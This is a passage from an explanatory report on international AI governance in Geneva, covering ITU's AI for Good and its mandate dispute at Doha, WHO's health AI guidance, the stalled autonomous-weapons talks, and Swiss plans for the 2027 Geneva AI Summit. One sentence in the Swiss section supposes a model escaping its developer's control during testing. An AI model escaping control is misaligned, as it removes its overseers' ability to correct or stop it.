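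ITU is open about the publicity it gets from AI for Good. ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) announced a summit "to showcase AI breakthroughs". In its report to the Council, the agency credited AI for Good with "viral moments that significantly elevate ITU's visibility and credibility".

ITU does not appear to have answered Kim directly. In the same report, it defends the event more generally, saying that governments come away with proven AI systems, useful contacts and guidance on using AI. Closing the 2026 event, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin said that governance, innovation and digital development "are not separate challenges". These practical benefits are a reasonable case for holding an exhibition, since a health ministry without AI specialists may learn more from a working system and the people who run it than from another declaration.

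But attendance and press coverage don't show whether the ministry ever used the system, and ITU has a poor record of measuring its results. Kim cites the agency's external auditor, Britain's National Audit Office, which approved the accounts for 2025 but found that many performance indicators were too vague to measure. Kim also cites the UN's inspectors. By January 2026 ITU had carried out 40% of the recommendations it had accepted from them, the lowest share among 28 organisations, which averaged 81%. Before the Doha conference, Australia proposed making AI for Good more transparent, funding it more securely and having the Council supervise it more closely.

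### The AI for Good Global Commission

The Commission, a group of prominent people who advise on AI, first met at the July 2026 summit. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is permanent vice-chair, and ITU provides the secretariat.

The AI commission started with 44 members, according to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*. They include heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies and the chief executives of Accenture, Qualcomm, Vodafone, FedEx, Grab, Cohere and Reliance Industries. Cohere is the only one of those seven companies that mainly develops AI models.

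The Commission cannot make rules or tell ITU's members what to do. It will meet once a year at the summit and issue "calls to action", which the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* describes as short statements of shared priorities with concrete initiatives attached. It covers trust in AI, access to AI, and the use of AI on global problems. At the first meeting, the commissioners called for urgent action on all three.

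The new Commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which ITU has run with UNESCO for more than 15 years. The Broadband Commission tracks the spread of internet access and encourages investment in it, and ITU credits it with shaping policy. Broadband was an easier subject because governments and phone companies both wanted more of it. The new Commission also plans to examine how much intervention is needed to make AI development responsible, and its members have conflicting interests on that question. Benioff's company, Salesforce, sells AI agents and would have to follow any rules on them that the Commission recommended.

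Neither the website nor the AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* names anyone the Commission answers to. The ITU Council can question Bogdan-Martin about the staff and money her agency gives it, but has no obvious authority over Kagame or Benioff. Members of the UN Scientific Panel must disclose conflicts of interest to the UN, while the Commission's overview contains no similar rule. These gaps matter less because the Commission can only make appeals, but governments should read those appeals as coming partly from companies with products to sell.

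### What ITU's mandate allows

Resolution 214, which ITU's members adopted in Bucharest in 2022, is the main legal basis for its work on AI. *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), as the resolution is titled, instructs ITU to act "within its mandate and core competencies". It directs ITU's efforts towards building networks that can support AI and using AI to make networks more efficient, and does not use the word "governance". It also calls for ITU to keep working with other UN agencies on beneficial uses of AI, including through AI for Good.

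How far ITU's mandate over AI reaches depends largely on how broadly one reads "ICTs", a term members did not define in the resolution. If it means only networks and the equipment attached to them, ITU may set a standard for AI that manages phone traffic but has no mandate over chatbots. A broader reading includes software and computing in general, which would cover almost any AI system.

In its report to the Council, ITU's secretariat argues that the agency's AI work rests on several ITU and UN resolutions, not Resolution 214 alone. These include the General Assembly's resolution on the Global Dialogue and two that ITU's members adopted, on standards in 2024 and on development in 2025. This is a good argument for helping with the Dialogue but a weaker one for advising governments on AI policy whenever they ask.

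The dispute continues an older one about the internet. Alexander, a former American official who managed the end of US government oversight of internet addresses, describes how Russia and China wanted governments in charge, while the United States and its allies wanted companies, engineers and civil society to share control. The ITU suits the first approach because only governments can vote on its mandate. Companies can take part in its study groups, but a government can block a standard that touches on public policy. In industry-led standards bodies, engineers and companies can approve a text without government approval.

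Government control of ITU can be an advantage for a country with no AI industry. A small state's telecoms ministry already has a vote at ITU, knows the staff and can get training there. Keeping engineers on the committees of several industry bodies is expensive by comparison. Kim thinks ITU would be wrong to neglect the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and cites a proposal from Saudi Arabia and Nigeria for cooperation on shared foundations as evidence of demand. But Kim warns that if ITU moves into general AI policy, it will duplicate other organisations' work and spread its money and responsibilities too thinly.

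The EU takes a similar position. It supports AI for Good, but in the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), ministers said ITU should stay focused on its mandate and avoid duplicating other bodies' work. They also opposed any increase in the basic unit ITU uses to calculate members' contributions. In March 2026, ITU had told its own Council that it needed more money for AI.

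The American position has hardened. In 2022, Canada and the United States proposed a resolution on AI, which became part of Resolution 214. In 2024, they joined Australia in proposing another resolution, on standards for AI "in support of telecommunications/ICTs". In both proposals, the countries accepted that ITU had a role in AI but tried to limit that role to communications.

In October 2026 the United States asked for much more, in an amendment that would have banned ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and removed references to shared concerns, according to a summary of *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The amendment would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, the same change the US government made to the name of its testing centre that month.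 Read literally, the ban would threaten ITU's governance course and its role in running the Global Dialogue.

The African, Arab and European regional groups and Australia each proposed other amendments to the resolution, as did China, India and Vietnam jointly. Rutkowski calls these five proposals modest. If he is right, no government in Doha formally asked for ITU to become an AI regulator, and the boldest proposal was the one to shrink ITU's role. ITU's work on AI governance seems to have grown mainly through projects, courses and requests from the General Assembly, without its members deciding to make it an AI authority.

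### What member states decided in Doha

The conference ran from 9 to 27 November 2026, and 179 member states took part. They re-elected Bogdan-Martin, an American who ran unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes, as Pham reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. The United States had left the WHO in January, but it campaigned for posts at ITU, whose decisions on frequencies and orbits are worth billions of dollars to American satellite companies. The United States and China both won seats on the Council and on the board that interprets the radio treaty, and Russia won a seat on neither.

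Seizo Onoe of Japan will run the standards branch, and Eric Fournier of France the radio branch. Adel Darwish of Bahrain is deputy secretary-general. In the development branch, Nele Leosk of Estonia unexpectedly defeated the incumbent, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe. None of the five elected leaders is now African, although much of ITU's AI training is meant for African countries.

Members agreed to promote the secure use of AI and make sure different systems can work together. They also backed international AI standards, best practices for "more efficient, resilient" communications technologies, and help for developing countries to build skills. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) gives the full list of priorities. The language on efficiency is close to that of 2022, and the priorities don't mention governance, which suits the United States and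 any other member that prefers a narrow mandate.

Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand ITU's work on AI. ITU can do more of this work, such as writing standards and training people, without gaining any authority over AI policy.

The exact wording of the mandate is harder to establish. The conference's decisions are in its Final Acts, which 158 states signed, but ITU restricted the provisional text to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The announced priorities do not show whether members accepted any part of the American ban or left governance out of the summary. If they rejected the ban and kept the 2022 wording, ITU can continue its governance courses under the same ambiguous phrase about ICTs.

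## What do the WHO and the other Geneva bodies govern?

WHO has more legal power than ITU to regulate AI, at least in medicine, but its AI guidance is only advisory. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons come closer to making new law. About 100 countries wanted to turn them into treaty negotiations, but Russia and the United States blocked this in November 2026.

### WHO's guidance on AI in health

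WHO published *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* in June 2021, after two years of work by a panel of experts. It sets out six principles, which in plain terms are:

- People should stay in control of medical decisions, and patients' privacy and consent need protection.
- Developers should show that a system is safe and accurate for its intended use.
- They should publish enough about it for regulators and the public to debate whether to use it.
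- Someone must answer for any harm, and patients need a way to seek redress.
- A system should work for people of every age, sex, income and ethnicity.
- Its users should keep checking that it works, limit its environmental cost and prepare staff for changes to their jobs.

Few health ministers would disagree with any of these, but they are hard to put into practice. Equal treatment is the clearest example, because a system trained mostly on patients in rich countries may perform badly elsewhere, as WHO warned at the time.

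*Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health* followed in October 2023 and is more useful to regulators. It covers documentation, risk management, validation, data quality, privacy and cooperation between the parties involved. A regulator could, for example, require a developer to report the sex and ethnicity of the people in its training data, and to test the system on patients whose records are not in that data.

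In January 2024 WHO issued guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images or other data and produce several kinds of output. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a familiar example. WHO identified five uses in health: diagnosis and care, answering patients' questions about symptoms and treatment, paperwork, training doctors and nurses, and research. It made more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health services. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency of a doctor to overlook an error because a machine made it.

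WHO's European office then surveyed governments on how prepared they were. *Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Health Systems* (November 2025) covers 50 of the region's 53 countries. AI already helped with diagnosis in 32 of them, but only four had a national strategy for AI in health. Only four had rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, although WHO had called for clear accountability four years earlier. Legal uncertainty was the most common obstacle, named by 43 countries.

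### How WHO's advice gains force, or doesn't

In its 2024 guidance, WHO recommended that governments require independent third parties to audit large models after release, once people use them widely in health. It also recommended that the auditors publish their results, broken down by, for example, age, race and disability.

WHO cannot make a government adopt its guidance, so a recommendation like this needs a national law to make it binding. Britain could address it through its existing rules on medical devices, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Since June 2025 those rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and to report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days at most. They apply to software as well as to scanners and pacemakers.

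British law therefore requires the monitoring that WHO wanted, but manufacturers do it themselves. The rules do not require an independent audit of each AI product or published results for different groups of patients. WHO deserves little credit for the monitoring requirement, because the British government consulted on it in 2021, more than two years before WHO published its guidance on large models.

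The rules also have a gap where WHO was most concerned. Software counts as a medical device in Britain only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The MHRA said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to qualify unless a developer adapted or marketed it for medical use. Asking an ordinary chatbot about chest pain falls under one of the five uses WHO listed, but the device rules do not cover the chatbot. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

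WHO's advice has had more effect where money followed it. In March 2021 its tuberculosis guidelines allowed software to replace a human reader in screening chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. But many countries with high rates of tuberculosis have too few radiologists, and their health ministries and donors look to WHO before choosing what to buy. The Global Fund, which finances much of the tuberculosis treatment in poorer countries, has paid for such software. WHO could influence these purchases without a new law because it gave a specific answer to a question buyers already had.

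### The joint initiative with ITU and WIPO

In July 2023, WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) started the Global Initiative on AI for Health. It replaced a focus group that ITU and WHO had run since 2018 to work out how to test medical AI. WHO contributes expertise on clinical evidence and ethics, ITU on technical standards, and WIPO on patents and other intellectual property rights.

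One of its products is a July 2025 brief on AI in traditional medicine. The three agencies describe researchers in Ghana and South Africa who use machine learning to identify medicinal plants, and others in South Korea who analyse traditional remedies for blood disorders. They also warn that companies could use AI to exploit a community's knowledge without its consent. The partnership makes sense here because the subject raises both medical questions about whether a remedy works and legal questions about who may profit from it. But this brief, too, is advice, and the initiative cannot approve a product or stop a company from selling one.

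### What the American withdrawal costs

The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and it left a year later. It had been the largest donor, providing close to a fifth of the organisation's money. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. That November WHO told them its workforce would shrink by nearly a quarter by the middle of 2026.

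These figures cover all of WHO's work, from polio to emergencies, so they don't show how much its AI work was cut. Writing guidance is fairly cheap, because outside experts do much of it. Helping a health ministry turn guidance into law takes staff in the country who know its regulators, which is harder with a quarter fewer people. The European survey suggests that governments need this help more than they need another set of principles.

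WHO also loses expertise and influence through the US withdrawal. Officials of the US Food and Drug Administration worked on the 2023 regulatory text, and most of the leading general-purpose models come from American companies. WHO never had the power to give those companies orders, and their home government is no longer a member that it can try to persuade.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Military AI is off the agenda at the summits and the Global Dialogue, but governments discuss its most contested part, autonomous weapons, in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had deployed them, and campaigners hope to repeat that success with autonomous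 weapons.

The parties began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement and leave open whether it would be a treaty. They met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a single draft.

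The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition would cover a drone that a soldier programs to attack any tank it finds, because setting the type of target beforehand does not count as intervening. It would not cover a drone that finds a tank by itself but waits for a soldier's approval to fire.

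The prohibitions in this draft mostly repeat existing law. They cover weapons that no one could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (the laws of war), attacks on civilians, and weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The more original part deals with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure it, states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
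- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- restrict its use to military objects within a defined area.

The draft uses "prohibited" for conduct that is mostly illegal already, and "should" for these practical limits, so a government could accept the whole text and still argue that it had not promised to limit how long its drones search for targets.

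The experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced it as an agreement among 128 countries, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week, according to the meeting transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria was less happy, saying at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch agreed in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks, but considered it good enough to start treaty negotiations.

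### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

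A majority was not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus. In practice the conference can adopt a text only if none of the parties present objects, so the last government to object can keep asking for changes. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this worked. He writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording is detailed:

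1. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda.
2. By Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon delegates were looking at a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
4. During the night this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
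5. At about two in the morning the text called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
6. By half past three both had gone, and states were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write this instrument. States will decide whether it will be binding only after the drafting ends, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

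Russia had stated its position openly in September, when its delegate told the other parties that the laws of war already apply to these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. He also thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. Farge's Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), attributes the weak outcome to Russia, while Løvold's headline names both Russia and the United States. But the objections Løvold reports from the last night are Russian. The United States may not have needed to object, since Russia was already doing so.

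The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that it could be seen as disappointing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". António Guterres had wanted treaty talks to be under way by the end of 2026.

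The result is some progress, because the experts' mandate has expanded from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. But the parties will decide in 2028 under the same rule, so Russia or the United States can refuse again, and the November agreement adds no consequences for refusing.

Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did so when they left the CCW and concluded their own treaty in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks. Russia, the United States and China joined neither, and five European countries near Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same problem, although it could still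 bind the many countries that buy such weapons. Russia, which has a veto in the CCW, told the September meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be "counterproductive".

### Rights, work, patents, trade and standards

**The Human Rights Council** consists of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. It adopts resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind governments. A July 2023 resolution on new digital technologies, including AI, asked the UN human rights office to map what UN bodies had already recommended. The office has gone further on its own. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist, though she had no power to impose one.

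**The International Labour Organization (ILO)** published an index in May 2025 that estimates each occupation's exposure to generative AI. One in four workers has a job with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed group, where women outnumber men. The ILO can also write conventions, and in June 2025 its members decided that planned standards for platform work, such as app-based food delivery, should include a binding convention. The draft covered automated systems that assign work or suspend a worker's account, and the ILO scheduled the final vote for June 2026.

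**WIPO** administers the main international treaties on patents and copyright. In a July 2024 report, it counted 54,000 patented inventions in generative AI between 2014 and 2023. More than 38,000 came from China, about six times the American number. WIPO has not settled whether a company may train a model on writers' and artists' work without permission, the dispute that matters most to them. National courts and legislatures are deciding that separately.

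**The World Trade Organization (WTO)** estimated in its *World Trade Report 2025* that AI could increase the value of world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040. Its older rules may matter more than its forecasts. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose.

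**ISO and IEC** write many of those standards through a joint committee on AI. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. Auditors can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management and does not show that a particular model is safe. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the EU's AI Act, so regulators may not adopt even a successful international standard.

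### Which of them can make binding rules?

| Body | Strongest instrument | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Regulations, including on the safety of medical products | Every member that does not opt out in time |
| CCW | Protocols, adopted by consensus | States that accept them |
| Human Rights Council | Resolutions, by majority vote | No one |
| ILO | Conventions, by a two-thirds vote | States that ratify them |
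| WIPO | Treaties | States that ratify them |
| WTO | Trade agreements and rulings on disputes | Members that are party to them |
| ISO and IEC | Standards | No one, unless a law or contract requires it |

A regulation adopted by WHO's assembly automatically applies to all members except those that reject it or enter a reservation before a deadline. WHO uses this method for its rules on reporting disease outbreaks. Its constitution also allows regulations on the safety of pharmaceutical "and similar products" in international trade. It is debatable whether diagnostic software belongs in that category, and members that have just cut WHO's budget are unlikely to try to regulate it this way.

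The WTO has the strongest tradition of enforcement, because a member can bring a case against another and eventually retaliate with tariffs. But the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

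## What does Switzerland want from the 2027 summit?

Switzerland wants the Geneva AI Summit to strengthen the city's international organisations, give smaller countries more say over AI and attract investment to Swiss research and industry. Until the summer of 2026 it also wanted to emphasise international law, but the plan it published in August does not mention the subject. The dates, venue and theme are settled, but in October the government was still refining the agenda.

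### From an offer to a theme

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, attended the Bletchley Park and Paris summits, and in Paris he said Switzerland was interested in hosting one. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council, the seven ministers who form the Swiss government, made hosting a summit its official intention. According to its announcement, the Council assumed that existing budgets, outside contributions and sponsors would cover the summit at no extra cost to the state. The Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) explains that ministers declared the funding secure in January 2026 and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit.

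Guy Parmelin, who holds Switzerland's one-year presidency for 2026, announced the summit in New Delhi on 19 February. He called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). He also met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi during the New Delhi summit. At that stage Switzerland had said only that it would hold the 2027 meeting in the first half of the year. Rösti gave the exact dates, 21 and 22 June, at the UN's Global Dialogue on 6 July.

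The main decisions came on 12 August and appear in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", the summit has two priorities:

1. AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all;
2. trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

The Federal Council also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. Her job is to coordinate the project, help shape the programme, persuade prominent people to take part and encourage initiatives that could come out of the meeting. Rösti's ministry leads the preparations, working with the ministries for foreign affairs and for economic affairs and research.

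### Money, sponsors and preparatory meetings

The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Rösti told an audience in Bern in September that the event would succeed despite a fairly small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

Sponsors will provide some of the money. The Federal Council has promised that they will have no influence on the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also highlights this promise. Sponsors and partners can still promote themselves around the official programme. The business association digitalswitzerland is an official partner and plans a large side event with the working title "Swiss/Global Hub for Trustworthy AI". Its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled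 for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026) describes the event as a way to connect Swiss organisations with important players abroad.

The preparatory meetings go by the name "Road to Geneva". Outside organisations run them, and the government approves them for the official programme. Four of those held in 2026 give an idea of the range:

- **Zurich, 1 April.** ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, held a launch workshop at the government's invitation. About 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society discussed what the summit should achieve, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. Two Swiss ambassadors moderated it, and ICT4Peace (2026) planned to report the results to a government consultation platform in Bern on 13 April.
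- **Bern, 15 September.** At digitalswitzerland's annual forum, the association presented early plans for a campaign to improve AI skills.
- **Lausanne, September.** Trust Valley, a digital security network in the Lake Geneva region, brought together companies, researchers and investors and presented 30 start-ups from 11 countries.
- **Saint-Sulpice, near Lausanne, 10 November.** A university centre's conference dealt with countries that depend on American and Chinese AI.

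These meetings are useful for finding out what Swiss companies and researchers want, but the government has to use diplomacy to find out what the United States or China would sign.

### Four aims that do not always fit together

**Strengthening International Geneva.** The February announcement offered the city's organisations a platform at the summit. Digitalswitzerland welcomed the decision the same day in *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* (2026), partly because it would strengthen "the standing of International Geneva". The first four summits had given governments a reason to discuss AI outside Geneva.

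Switzerland does not want the summit to compete with the bodies the country already hosts. Thomas Schneider, an ambassador at the Swiss communications office, promised in New Delhi that Switzerland would try not to duplicate processes that already work. Schneider's *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026) lists several to build on, including AI for Good and the UN's Internet Governance Forum. An article on the website of Diplo, a Geneva-based foundation helping with the preparations, argues for strengthening international organisations "rather than sidelining" them (Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*).

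Schneider also explained why Switzerland is not asking for a new world authority on AI by comparing AI to engines. No single institution governs every engine, but thousands of technical, legal and social rules cover the vehicles, the roads, the drivers and the people they might injure. Countries have harmonised the rules for aircraft more than those for cars, because aircraft cross borders.

The comparison works well for AI in a hospital or a tractor. But a company can release a frontier model in one country and have users all over the world the same day. By Schneider's reasoning, such models should be closer to aircraft and need more common rules than most AI.

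**A voice for smaller states.** Parmelin urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. In July Rösti listed developing countries' participation among the subjects Switzerland would press in 2027, La Télé reported. The main Swiss project in this area is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which promotes AI research and a fairer distribution of its benefits across regions. Parmelin presented it in October as a way to continue India's work for the Global South, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

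Switzerland has its own reasons to worry about dependence on the major powers. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), from the organisers of the November conference, points to American export controls on frontier models and to unpredictable AI costs, both of which had affected countries like Switzerland early in the year. The Emirates, Switzerland's partner for the summit, has a small population but is a very large investor in AI, as France found in 2025. A coalition of "smaller states" that includes the Emirates will have different interests from one made up of countries without computing power.

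**Promoting Swiss research and industry.** In Bern, Rösti said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers "the best basis for investing in AI projects" (translated from German). He expected Swiss companies and researchers to supply most of the "innovation" in the theme, while the state would contribute to "trust" through international cooperation. Every host has used its summit to promote its own economy, and France did so on a far larger scale. Wanting to impress investors gives a host a reason to avoid public quarrels with the companies and governments it has invited.

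**International law.** In February Parmelin said the summit would focus on the legal side of AI and on building commonly accepted rules. Switzerland had the Council of Europe's convention on AI in mind. Schneider chaired its negotiations among 55 countries. Parmelin called the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI and encouraged India to consider joining, according to The Tribune's *Principles established at India AI Impact Summit provide good guidance*.

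Switzerland still has to adapt its own law to the treaty. *Geneva as a stage*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), explains that the government planned to publish a draft for consultation by the end of 2026, aimed first at the public sector, with a few targeted measures for private companies. Switzerland could more easily recommend the treaty to others in June 2027 if it had already ratified it.

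### What disappeared in August

The August priorities are narrower than the February announcement. In February the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) promised support for a "rules‑based international order" and a platform for discussing international law and fundamental rights. Swiss officials repeated both points in late June to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Seven weeks later, the strategic direction omitted both, along with International Geneva. Its only reference to the aim of helping smaller countries is the phrase "progress for all".

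The government has not explained the change. One likely reason is that the United States can accept the new priorities much more easily, since hardly any government objects to prosperity or trust. In New Delhi, it had rejected global governance of AI, and it would have seen a summit devoted to international law as a provocation.

The August text is stronger than the New Delhi Declaration in one respect, because it restores the word "safe". But it applies the word to the use of AI, and a model that escapes its developer's control during testing is dangerous before anyone uses it. The communications office describes the two priorities as deliberately open, so that the programme can adapt to a fast-changing field (Swiss Federal Office of Communications). Legal questions could return, but Parmelin cannot ensure this because another minister will hold the presidency in June 2027.

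### Doubts at home

The sharpest Swiss criticism, that the summit is not ambitious enough, comes from Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. He wants the summit to produce concrete results. Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, and for the standards and laboratories to test models independently. He would also change the theme to "Innovation through Trust", because hospitals and power companies will not adopt AI they cannot rely on.

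He proposes a Swiss model for each task:

- The National Test Institute for Cybersecurity would become an independent tester of AI, as the Spiez Laboratory is for chemical and biological hazards.
- Geneva would do for the riskiest AI what Basel does for banking, and become the place where countries negotiate the rules.
- A decentralised "CERN for AI" would pool research, with Switzerland contributing its open-source language model, Apertus, and its Alps supercomputer.

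The testing institute is the most practical of these, since Switzerland has no member in the international network of testing bodies. Like the British institute, it would need companies' consent to test models before release.

The Basel Committee would be a hard model for the AI summits to follow. It cannot make law, but its members are central banks and supervisors that already regulate banks at home, so they can carry out what they agree. Most governments at an AI summit have no comparable authority over frontier developers. The committee also has a permanent secretariat and meets several times a year.

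Andrey and colleagues from every parliamentary group have submitted motions asking for this kind of ambition and the money to pay for it. He writes that the Federal Council hesitated at first, then recommended that parliament accept the motions, and now speaks more boldly about the summit in public. His column does not give an amount. The government first planned to spend nothing extra, so its support for the motions is a real change, but new institutions would cost far more than a two-day conference.

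Participants in the Zurich workshop had more modest hopes, closer to what 6 million francs can fund. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) found broad agreement that Switzerland's advantage lies in bringing people together and in practical governance rather than in scale. Contributors wanted infrastructure that outsiders can audit and tools that remain useful after the summit.

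### What could Geneva change about the series?

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues compared ways of organising the series. Their memo is the most thorough proposal for reform, but it is not detached. One of its main authors led Britain's work on the Bletchley Park summit, and another works for Google DeepMind, whose industry would get a place in the core group they recommend. The table summarises their arguments for and against each option.

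| Decision | Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation among core countries | Predictable; each gets a turn | A country may not be ready when its turn comes |
| | Bids and a vote | Hosts have money and commitment | Favours rich countries; can cause political tension |
| | Rotation among regions | Wider representation | Regions differ in capacity |
| | Two or more hosts together | They share costs and bring different views | Deadlock if they disagree |
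| Secretariat | The host, with a small team | Cheap and flexible | New hosts lose their predecessors' knowledge |
| | A small standing team plus the host's staff | Some institutional memory | Needs continuous funding |
| | A permanent, independent office | Can track promises between summits | Costly and hard to negotiate; some may distrust the body that houses it |
| Participants | The host invites | Quick; guests suit the agenda | Guest lists vary; can look like favouritism |
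| | Fixed members that meet set criteria | Focused talks and stronger commitment | A few powers may dominate; criteria are hard to agree |
| | Core members plus the host's guests | Continuity and fresh views | Tension between members and guests |
| | Every country | Broadest legitimacy | Hard to reach decisions; weak results |
| Agenda | The host decides | Clear responsibility | Earlier work may lapse |
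| | Parallel groups, such as business and civil society | More voices and expertise | Difficult to coordinate |
| | Three successive hosts plan together | Continuity over several summits | Larger countries may dominate; less room to react |
| | An international steering committee | Long-term direction | Political disputes; one interest may capture it |
| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups in between | Predictable and less work | May be too slow for the technology |
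| | About every six months | Responsive | Strains hosts and participants |
| | Yearly, with an interim meeting of core countries | Time to review progress and new science | Creates two classes of participant |

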